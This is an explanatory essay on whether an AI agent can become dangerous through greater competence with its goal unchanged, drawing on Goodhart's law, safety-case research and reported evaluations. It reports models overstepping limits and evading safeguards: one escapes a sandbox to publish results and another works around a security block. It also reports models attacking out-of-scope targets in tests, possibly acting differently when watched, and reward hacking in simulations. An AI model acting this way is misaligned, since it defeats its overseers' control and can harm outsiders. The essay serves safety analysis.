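# Can a capable agent become dangerous through greater competence alone, with its goal unchanged?

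## What stays the same and what changes

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses its actions for their results, such as a person, a company, or a program that books flights. Suppose an agent wishes no one harm and keeps the same goal, but gets better at pursuing it. Can that improvement alone make a safe agent dangerous? The question matters in practice for AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious damage, because developers deliberately make new systems more competent and often leave the assigned task unchanged. But the question is about means and ends, so it also applies to people and companies.

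The word "goal" can be used in a weak sense. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* ("x-risk" means existential risk) counts a system as goal-directed if it systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. People meet this definition even though they are inconsistent. An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake, while it pursues an *instrumental goal* only because that helps with a final goal, as when a traveller wants a ticket in order to make a journey. The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) says that the philosopher Nick Bostrom apparently never defines "final goal" in his book on superintelligence, and explains the term by saying that everything else an agent does serves its final goals.

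*Competence*, or capability, is how well an agent finds and carries out actions that achieve its goal. This definition resembles Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", quoted in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026). Neither definition specifies which goals the agent has.

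Designers can rarely measure what they want, so they use a substitute. The *intended objective* is what the designer or user wants, and the *proxy objective* is the measurable substitute that they train or tell the agent to optimize. An agent's final goal may be either of these or something else. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against conflating the criterion used in training, the instruction at deployment, and the objective that best describes the system's behavior; training a system with a reward does not establish that it pursues that reward in use. So "the goal stayed the same" is a claim about the agent's final goal, and an unchanged instruction does not prove it.

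*Harm* covers damage to people or to things they depend on. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts physical, emotional, financial and environmental harms, and loss of autonomy. Engineers need a more precise threshold, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives one in an example safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for a company named RobotCorp. It defines unacceptable harm as any death, more than one casualty, or a loss above $10 million, over the lifetime of the products that RobotCorp's coding agent helps to make.

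### Early statements of the problem

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the worry early, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The paper starts with checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. The programmer wanted them to win, so the improvement did no damage. Wiener then turned to cases where the purpose fits less well. A bottle factory run for maximum productivity can bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learns strategy from a war game may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices national survival, if the rules for victory do not match what the country wants. Wiener advised checking beforehand that the machine's purpose is the one people truly want and not a "colorful imitation" of it. He gave this advice for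 machines that act too fast, or too irrevocably, for anyone to step in, a condition that people sometimes omit when they retell the story.

The computer scientist Arthur Samuel answered Wiener in the same journal that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that nobody put in. He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these", which is another name for instrumental goals. This is a fair reply to talk of machines having wills, but it doesn't resolve the bottle factory problem, because the flood of bottles derives from the owner's own instruction with nothing added.

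Half a century later, Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about logical possibility, so it does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a machine the goal they choose.

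One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent might grasp moral truths and be moved to act on them, in which case its competence could not rise very far without changing its goal. Bostrom replies by narrowing "intelligence" to instrumental rationality, meaning skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be called irrational, but he can still plan superbly. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1* makes the same move and suggests the word "efficiency" instead, since "intelligence" has too many connotations. The reply shows that greater competence with an unchanged goal is logically possible, but a definition cannot settle how far real systems can gain this narrow skill without anything else changing. Training may well shift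 competence and goals together.

The best-known short version of this argument is Stephen Hawking's. A teacher of AI asked him on Reddit how to answer students who thought the danger was evil machines. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking replied in October 2015, as reprinted in Tegmark's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015). That sentence alone is a stronger claim than he made, because in the next one he said that a very capable AI means trouble *if* its goals are not aligned with ours. His example was an engineer in charge of a green hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill. The engineer has nothing against ants. If the same engineer had a shovel instead of a dam, most of the ants would be safe.

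### Malice, indifference and error

Hawking's engineer shows indifference, which is easy to confuse with malice or error. An agent acts from *malice* when the harm is part of what it wants, so that it would give something up to bring the harm about. It acts from *indifference* when the harm doesn't matter to its goal, so that the slightest gain is enough to make it either accept the harm or avoid it. It acts in *error* when it does harm because it believes something false or carries out its plan badly, and would have acted otherwise had it known or managed better. To distinguish error from indifference, one can tell the agent, without hindering it, exactly what its plan will do to people. If it drops the plan, it was in error.

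Published taxonomies mostly use other distinctions. *The AI risk repository* (2024) classifies risks from a large body of literature by whether the harm was an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. This puts the engineer who knowingly floods the anthill in the same category as someone who floods it out of hatred for ants. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) classifies harms by what the system knew (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). A system that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent is misaligned, while one that did not know the consequences made a mistake. An indifferent agent can fall into either category, depending on whether it worked out what its plan would do to people. This is awkward for a question about growing competence, because an agent that became better at predicting consequences would move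 from "mistake" to "misalignment" while its goal and conduct stayed the same.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) draws a more relevant distinction between competence-based hazards, where a system succeeds at something people do not want, and incompetence-based ones, where it seems to try and fails at something they do want. Jha and colleagues similarly distinguish harms caused by misdirected competence from harms caused by incompetence. The two can occur together. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* describes a system that plans very well but understands side effects badly, and so carries out an unsafe plan competently. Better foresight would help if the system had overlooked the damage by mistake, but an indifferent agent could foresee the damage perfectly and still go ahead.

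Misuse falls outside this question because the harm is already part of the user's goal, even though a more competent system makes the result worse. Chin treats intent and competence as separate dimensions of risk, and classes chemical and biological attacks as both intentional and competent. The RobotCorp safety case likewise assigns all harms from human malice to a separate misuse case. It places scenarios with several causes in the branch that matches the dominant cause, but notes that this rule has not yet been tested on hybrid cases.

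### Four ways an agent can grow more dangerous

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a case in which a company instructs an AI agent to reduce churn, the rate at which customers cancel. The agent discovers that aggressive, guilt-laden messages lower the rate, and it escalates into harassment. The company meant no harm. If an earlier version of the agent sent polite reminders, at least four different changes could explain why the present one harasses people.

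The agent may have acquired a new final goal. For example, further training might have led it to pursue more replies for their own sake. Bostrom argues that agents generally have reason to resist such changes, because an agent that loses its present goal is less likely to achieve it, but he lists exceptions. An agent might make keeping promises a final goal so that others will trust it in a deal, or discard a part of its goal that is too unlikely to matter to justify the storage it takes up.

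An agent can also become dangerous with its goal and skill unchanged, when a new setting reveals that its goal was never the intended one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Suppose an agent writes messages to customers, and the customers who stayed during training were always the contented ones. The agent would have sent the same messages whether it had learned to keep customers content or to stop them cancelling, so nobody could tell which goal it had. Once the product is one that people have good reason to quit, the two goals lead to different messages.

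Third, the agent may have adopted new instrumental goals for the same final goal. It has worked out that guilt keeps people subscribed, so it now aims to make them feel guilty. Bostrom notes that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns. In his extreme example, a machine's only final goal is to calculate digits of pi. It cooperates with people for as long as cooperation yields the most digits, and takes a "sinister turn" as soon as it expects more digits from destroying them, with its final goal unchanged.

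Finally, the agent may execute the same plans better. For example, it may have always sent customers guilt-laden messages, which they deleted because the writing was clumsy, and now it writes them well.

The question about competence concerns new instrumental goals and better execution. In both cases, the final goal may have been faulty from the start. It plainly was in the harassment case, because the company cared about more than the cancellation rate. "Competence alone" therefore means that only competence changed between the harmless agent and the harmful one, not that competence would do damage whatever the goal.

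### A worked example

Suppose an agent's final goal is a high score on a proxy, and only two of its possible plans matter. Plan A scores 10 on the proxy and is worth 10 to the people the agent serves. Plan B scores 12 and is worth minus 100 to them. For the churn agent, A is the polite reminder and B is the harassment. The agent always knows about A and searches for something better. Whenever it finds B, it chooses B because B scores higher.

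| | Chance of finding B | Average proxy score | Average worth to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | 0.1% | 10.002 | 9.89 |
| Stronger agent | 90% | 11.8 | −89 |

The values in the last column are 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−100) = 9.89 for the weaker agent and 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89 for the stronger one. If *p* is the chance of finding B, the average proxy score is 10 + 2*p* and the average worth is 10 − 110*p*. As *p* increases, the proxy score rises and the worth falls, dropping below zero once *p* passes one in eleven, or about 9%. Both agents have the same goal and the same rule for choosing.

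The same figures apply to better execution. Suppose both agents know of B and attempt it every time, but the weaker one succeeds once in a thousand tries and otherwise falls back on A.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that a plan like B exists, that the stronger agent can carry it out, and that nothing stops it. For such a plan to exist, the proxy has to rank a bad plan above a good one. A numerical difference between the proxy and the true worth is not enough, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, doubling every score or adding a constant to all of them leaves the agent's choices unchanged. They also prove that if the proxy differs from the true worth by at most ε on *every* available plan, the plan with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best plan. The best plan scores at least its worth minus ε, the chosen plan scores at least as high as that, and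 the chosen plan's worth is at least its score minus ε. With an ε of 1, people could lose at most 2 points compared with the best plan, and plan B, whose score exceeds its worth by 112, could not exist.

The other assumption is that the goal gives no weight to the damage B does. B's worth of minus 100 can be treated as 12 points of benefit minus 112 points of damage. An agent that gave the damage even 2% of its proper weight would value B at 12 − 2.24 = 9.76, below A's 10, and would still choose A however good it became at searching. Such a small weight is enough only because B scores just two points higher than A on the proxy. If a plan had a larger advantage, the agent would need to give its damage more weight to reject it.

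The guarantee with ε is hard to obtain in practice because it has to cover every plan the agent could choose, including those nobody has seen it try. Someone who ran the weaker agent a hundred times would have about a 90% chance of seeing only plan A, where the proxy is exactly right, and so of measuring zero error.

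## Boundaries that held only because no agent could cross them

In the worked example, the weaker agent almost never found plan B, so a hundred trial runs would probably have made it look safe. An agent's *option set* consists of the plans it can both find and carry out. Greater competence enlarges this set, mostly with harmless plans such as shorter routes or faster code. But some of the new plans may lie beyond an *untested boundary*, a limit that no earlier agent could cross. Although people have seen many agents stay inside it, they have never seen what an agent does when it could leave.

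### Three reasons for staying within a limit

Suppose an agent keeps a company's books and has never moved money out of the company's account without permission. Its goal may weigh against unauthorized transfers, so that it would decline to make one even if it knew how. Something else may prevent them, such as a bank that holds every transfer until a manager signs. Or the agent may not have found a way to make one. The company's records look the same in all three cases.

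Inability is the only one of these reasons that greater competence alone can remove. Once the agent works out how to make transfers, the money is at risk even if the agent's goal and the bank stay the same.

Enforcement weakens as agents become more capable, because they can get past more barriers. It need not fail, since the bank can improve its checks too. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents got out of a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because the agents will be much more capable in six months. Her warning assumes that future agents will have the same motivations as these ones, just as this report's question assumes an unchanged goal.

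A weight in the goal still restrains an agent that becomes more competent, but only if the weight is large enough. As with plan B, a small weight rules out only plans with a small advantage, and a more competent bookkeeping agent will find transfers with larger advantages. Its developer could change the objective to forbid each such plan after discovering it, but this would not cover plans that nobody has discovered yet.

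### Finding a way and taking it

The chance that an agent crosses a limit during a run is the product of two chances:

*P*(crossing) = *f* × *t*

Here *f* is the chance that the agent finds a workable way to cross the boundary, and *t* is the chance that it uses that way once it has found it. Competence raises *f* and enforcement lowers it. The other factor, *t*, is a *propensity*, meaning what an agent tends to do when it could do otherwise.

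Suppose a clumsy agent finds a way across the boundary in 0.1% of runs and always takes it, while a restrained agent finds one in half of its runs and takes it once in every 500 of those runs. Each crosses in 0.1% of runs, so nobody could tell them apart by counting crossings. If both improve until they find a way across in 90% of runs, and each is still as likely to take it as before, the clumsy agent crosses in 90% of runs and the restrained one in 0.18%.

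A long record without crossings does not rule out a low crossing rate. If an agent crosses with probability *p* per run, the chance of seeing no crossing in 3,000 runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.1% and smaller when *p* is larger. Testers who see no crossing can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. For *n* clean runs, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble later ones. Even then, a rate of 0.1% would mean about a thousand crossings in a million runs.

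More importantly, the bound applies to *f* × *t* for that agent in that setting. It doesn't carry over to a more competent agent, whose *f* is different, and it barely constrains *t*. If *f* is 0.1%, the agent will find a way in only about three of 3,000 runs on average. If it declines all three times, *t* could still be nearly two in three, because an agent with that *t* would decline three times in a row about 5% of the time. There is also a 5% chance that the agent would never find a way, and then the testers would learn nothing about *t*.

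One remedy is to give the agent a way to cross the boundary in a simulation where no one can get hurt, so that *f* is close to 1 and the crossings measure *t*. This works only if the agent behaves in the simulation as it would outside. It may behave better than usual if it recognizes the test, or worse if it believes nothing is real.

### Persistence and OpenAI's long-running model

An agent can also raise *f* by trying more often, without getting better at any single attempt. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, five attempts give about a 2.5% chance of at least one success, and 200 attempts give 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The 63% figure holds only if the attempts are independent. An agent that keeps repeating the same mistake will do worse, and one that learns from each failure will do better.

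If each of the 3,000 clean test runs contained one attempt, the 0.1% bound would still allow about an 18% chance of at least one success in a run with 200 attempts.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a real case of this kind. It involved an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a mathematical conjecture. In one evaluation, the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Instead, the model spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and published the results on the contest's public GitHub page. Earlier models had given up when they met the same obstacle.

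The direct damage was slight, but OpenAI could not undo it. Although the company closed the entry quickly, other contestants had already seen it, and several later records built on the idea.

On a simple reading, *f* rose and *t* stayed the same. OpenAI writes that the earlier models gave up on the publishing step, which slightly supports this reading because it suggests that they too had set out to publish. If so, the barrier kept the results inside, and the earlier models' failure to publish was not evidence of restraint. But this is an inference from one sentence in a company's blog post, which gives no count of runs. OpenAI also does not report whether any earlier model would have published after finding a way out.

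The model's instructions also conflicted. The contest's rules tell entrants to publish on GitHub, so the model obeyed one instruction at the expense of another. This explains why it tried to publish, but it is a weaker explanation for the hour it spent trying to get past the sandbox, because the sandbox was a fairly strong hint about which instruction OpenAI meant to come first.

The model may have crossed the boundary partly because it forgot the instruction about Slack. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed within bounds for longer. Forgetting an instruction is a lack of competence, so if the model forgot this one, the crossing was partly an error, made because it could work for longer than it could remember its instructions. OpenAI does not say whether this happened in the contest. One could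 find out by restoring the model to the point just before it published, reminding it of the instruction, and seeing whether it stopped.

In another case from the same post, an automated security check blocked the model as it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model worked around the check and openly said so, both to the user and in its reasoning. Forgetfulness does not explain this case, because the model clearly had the barrier in mind.

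It is also unclear whether persistence is purely a form of competence. An agent may keep trying because it has the skill to manage a long project, or because training rewarded it for never giving up, which would be a change in disposition. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the two. The case therefore shows that a more persistent model can cross a boundary that stopped its predecessors, but competence may not be the only thing that changed.

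### Did skill rise, or willingness?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has compared successive models on the same tasks. In the simulated comparison described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, September 2026), GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. These unrounded figures are from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

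Each run gave the model a hard cybersecurity exercise, a list of systems it was allowed to attack, and a summary of earlier attempts, which had all failed. The simulated internet seemed to have been left open by accident. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block such attacks and wrote the scenarios to bring out this behavior, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use. The rates are still a product of *f* and *t*. Souly and colleagues treat them as a lower bound because some runs stalled at a practical obstacle until the budget ran out.

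One variation comes closer to isolating *t*. AISI took the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of bounds and added one sentence: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, which is still about 8%. The added sentence did not reduce the model's skill, so the drop must have come mainly from the model being less willing to look for a way out of bounds or to use one.

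*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to eight models and examined the reasoning they wrote as they worked. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver an attack on an outsider, and its main stated reason when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
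| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.5 attempted no deliveries in 500 runs, which puts its rate below about 0.6% by the 3/*n* approximation, though the true bound is looser because the runs reused the same 100 scenarios. This result did not predict the higher rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that practical barriers may partly explain why rates rose with capability from GPT-5.5 to those two models, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory before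 reaching the turn limit in 153 of 200 runs, so its 8% rate might have been higher in longer runs.

Three later Anthropic models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, complicate this account because they attacked far less often than Mythos 5. It would be good news if *t* had fallen faster than *f* rose. However, these models also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested, and AISI cannot tell whether they had become more restrained or just better at spotting the test. The reasons in the table are also uncertain, because they come from the models' written reasoning, which often mixed several motives and may not reflect what drove the behavior.

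GPT-6 Astra raises a different worry, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. A model may attack more readily if it thinks its targets are imaginary, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that this might explain part of the increase over GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's own tests, however, found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope, according to Astra's system card. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about unauthorized transactions and the circumvention of controls after tests in realistic browsing and office settings.

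The two sets of results can both be right. Astra may be less inclined to cross a limit but far better at finding a way across it when a task is hard and the permitted routes have failed. AISI's rate rose about 4.6-fold between the models, so if *t* had halved, *f* would have had to rise about ninefold. This is only one possible explanation, because nobody has measured the two factors separately for these models and the settings differ in many other ways.

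### Safety arguments that rest on inability

Developers use the same three reasons when they argue that a system is safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *inability* arguments (the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting), *control* arguments (it could not do so given the measures around it) and *trustworthiness* arguments (it could, but it will not). An inability argument is that *f* is negligible even without restrictions, a control argument is that *f* is negligible with them, and a trustworthiness argument is about *t*. The paper adds a fourth kind, deference to credible AI advisors, for systems too complex for people to judge.

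To make an inability argument, a *red team*, a group that plays the attacker, first lists the ways in which the system or its users could cause a catastrophe. It then designs simpler tasks that any system capable of those plans should be able to do. The developers train the system to do these tasks, so that it doesn't fail merely from lack of practice. If it still fails, they must argue that it will keep failing for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or people modify it. Clymer and colleagues consider the list a weak point because the red team is unlikely to think of every strategy, including whatever software other people may later build around the model.

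*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on a system's inability to cause harm, but that later ones will not, because systems will eventually cross dangerous capability thresholds if progress continues. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) makes a similar point about safety arguments based on control. Both kinds of argument work only if the system's capabilities are below some threshold, so both should fail for sufficiently advanced systems.

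A boundary that holds only because no agent can cross it can fail quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberate weakness, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's results imply a success rate above roughly 78%, with 95% confidence. AISI had asked the models to break in, so the results are evidence of their ability to do so, not their willingness.

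Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three limits on the result. A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, no human defenders were watching, and the network was small and unlike most real ones. Still, within one generation, models went from failing every run to succeeding in every run. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded failure in most runs and could have led to the false conclusion that the model was incapable of the task. AISI has found more generally that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes the capability that a test measures.

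In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that the model cannot cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing objectives that its developers did not intend. It reasons that scheming on that scale would require both great skill at stealth and *situational awareness*, an understanding of the system's own circumstances, and that tests indicate the model lacks at least one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the clarity of this argument but objects that developers are actively building many of the abilities whose absence it relies on, because those abilities also make products more useful. The reviewers want a safety case to specify how long it remains valid and what observed behavior would invalidate it.

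They also doubt that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. Proving that a system lacks some ability is of little use if the harm can happen without that ability.

Developers therefore have to redo an inability argument before deploying a more competent agent, whether the gain comes from a new model, further training, or better tools and software. They also have to redo it when they give the same agent more time, more attempts or wider access, since each can raise *f* with no change to the model. Clymer and colleagues add that regulators should reassess a system whenever its developers want to extend its approval period. After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI paused access, trained the model further, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored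 limited access. It reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is evidence only about that model under those safeguards, not about its successor.

Failed attempts should also trigger a review. If an agent tries to get past a barrier and gives up, the count of crossings stays the same, but the attempt shows that the agent's *t* may be well above zero. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery in AISI's test, but its stated reasons for stopping were mostly practical. A developer who recorded those reasons would have had grounds to expect trouble from a more capable successor with the same inclinations.

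## What happens when an imperfect measure is optimized harder

In the worked example, the proxy was exactly right about plan A and badly wrong about plan B. Many measures fail gradually instead. A call center that pays its staff for each call they finish may get faster service at first, but later the staff may start hanging up on difficult customers. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Goodhart's law* is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This shorter version doesn't explain what goes wrong with the measure, or whether optimizing it harder does damage or only wastes effort.

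### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Basketball can illustrate all four, with a player's height as the measure and skill as the goal.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so anyone who selects for the measure also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a team that drafts players on height alone. Its recruits will be good on average, but not as good as one would predict from their height. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of the four types because it affects every inexact measure.

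In *extremal* Goodhart, selecting for high values of a measure leads to cases unlike those in which people observed its relationship to the goal. Height generally helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 meters, needed leg braces to walk. The relationship can fail because it was only an approximation that fit ordinary cases, or because it changes past a threshold, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Manheim and Garrabrant model the second case by setting the goal equal to the measure plus one constant below the threshold and plus a different constant above it, so observations from below the threshold can't be used to estimate the second constant.

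*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, high-heeled shoes make basketball players taller without improving their play. *Adversarial* Goodhart happens when someone else with different aims knows about the measure and exploits it, as when college players exaggerate their height to impress scouts.

Greater competence worsens only some of the four kinds of failure. Under regressional Goodhart, a better search produces more disappointment but still a better result, as the arithmetic below shows. Extremal failures get worse because a stronger agent reaches further into unusual cases. *Embedded Agency* adds that in these failures behavior changes sharply as a system is scaled up, which makes them harder to anticipate. Causal failures also get worse if the agent's final goal is the proxy, since any new skill may be a new way to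 move the measure directly. Adversarial failures get worse if the players become better at lying about their heights, but not if the scouts become better at catching them. An AI system that pursues the proxy for its own sake is like the players, and its designer is like the scouts.

### The arithmetic of harder selection

Suppose each plan has a true value *V* and a proxy score *U* = *V* + *X*, where *X* is the error. Let *V* and *X* be independent, each with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). An agent compares *n* plans and picks the one with the highest score.

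True value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so a high score is on average half true value and half error, or E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *u*/2. If *m* is the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws, the winning score averages √2 × *m* and the winner's true value averages *m*/√2.

| Plans compared | Average winning score | Winner's average true value | Average true value if the agent could select on *V* |
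|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The gap between score and true value keeps widening, but the true value keeps rising too. Noisier measures slow that rise without reversing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal errors. If *V* is the true value and *X* is the error, each extra point of proxy score brings Var(*V*)/(Var(*V*) + Var(*X*)) points of true value. Even if the error had nine times the variance of the true value, an extra point of score would still bring a tenth of a point of true value.

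The result changes if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of high-scoring plans falls back to the average of all plans as the required score rises.

Suppose *V* is still standard normal, but the chance that the error exceeds *x* is 1/*x*² for every *x* above 1. A plan of true value *v* needs an error of *u* − *v* to score *u*, and for large *u* that error is about 1 + 3*v*/*u* times as likely as an error of *u*. Weighting plans by this factor gives those that score *u* an average true value of about 3/*u*. Among 100 plans, the top score is around 10, so the top plan's true value averages about 0.3. Among 10,000 plans, the top score is around 100,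 and the average falls to about 0.03.

That drop from 0.3 to 0.03 already counts as over-optimization, because the agent would have done better to stop at 100 plans. But when the error is independent of the true value, a higher true value never lowers a plan's chance of winning, so the winner is never worse on average than a random plan. Independent error can therefore make optimization useless, but not harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, draw a related distinction between a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, and a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which one applies.

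Independence is a strong assumption, but a weaker one may not be enough. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of true value. Mediocre plans, those with a true value between −1 and 1, have a normal error with standard deviation 2, and all other plans have no error. A plan can then score at least 6 only if its true value is at least 6, which is true of about one plan in a billion, or if it is a mediocre plan with a large positive error, which is about a million times as common. However hard the agent selects, it keeps choosing mediocre plans. Kwa and colleagues say the true value of the selected plans approaches 0. It actually approaches 1, because the best mediocre plans need the smallest error to reach a given score, but this doesn't change their conclusion.

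Selecting by score can do worse than picking at random only if high scores come at the expense of something people value. Suppose a reply of *s* paragraphs scores *s* points and is worth *s* − *s*²/10 to its reader. Its worth peaks at 2.5 for five paragraphs, falls to zero at ten, and is −20 at twenty. Someone who checked only replies of up to five paragraphs would see score and worth always rise together.

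### Nine faulty rewards in four simulations

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents do more damage when they optimize a faulty proxy. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Their four simulations covered self-driving cars in traffic, government policy during the COVID epidemic, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulation, they defined a true reward and one or more deliberately faulty proxies. Some proxies gave a consideration the wrong weight, some replaced one consideration with another, and some measured a consideration over too small an area. They then trained neural networks of different sizes on the proxies and scored them on the true reward.

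| Simulation | Faulty proxies | True reward fell in larger networks | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin doses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The best-known case involves cars that join a highway from a ramp. The agent controls the acceleration of the self-driving cars, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The designers want short commutes but reward a proxy, the average speed of all cars. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learn to stop the self-driving cars on the ramp so that they never merge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 18 cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp. If all 20 drive at 80 km/h after the merge, the average is 80. If the two stay stopped on the ramp and the other 18 drive at 100, the average is 90, even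 though two cars never arrive.

Pan and colleagues call such a jump from one strategy to another a *phase transition*. It matters for safety because the smaller networks' results gave no sign of it. The researchers also tried to detect the bad strategies automatically, by comparing each network's actions with those of a smaller, trusted one. Each detector did little better than guessing, or worse than guessing, on at least one task.

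Pan and colleagues mainly measured capability by network size, which they varied by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. They also varied three other things, each in a single simulation. Longer training in Riverraid first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered it in that game. Finer control of the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward. More COVID testing, which gives the agent better information, lowered it slightly. In these last two experiments the proxy reward hardly changed, so the agents were no better at their goal, and the results are weak evidence about competence as defined here.

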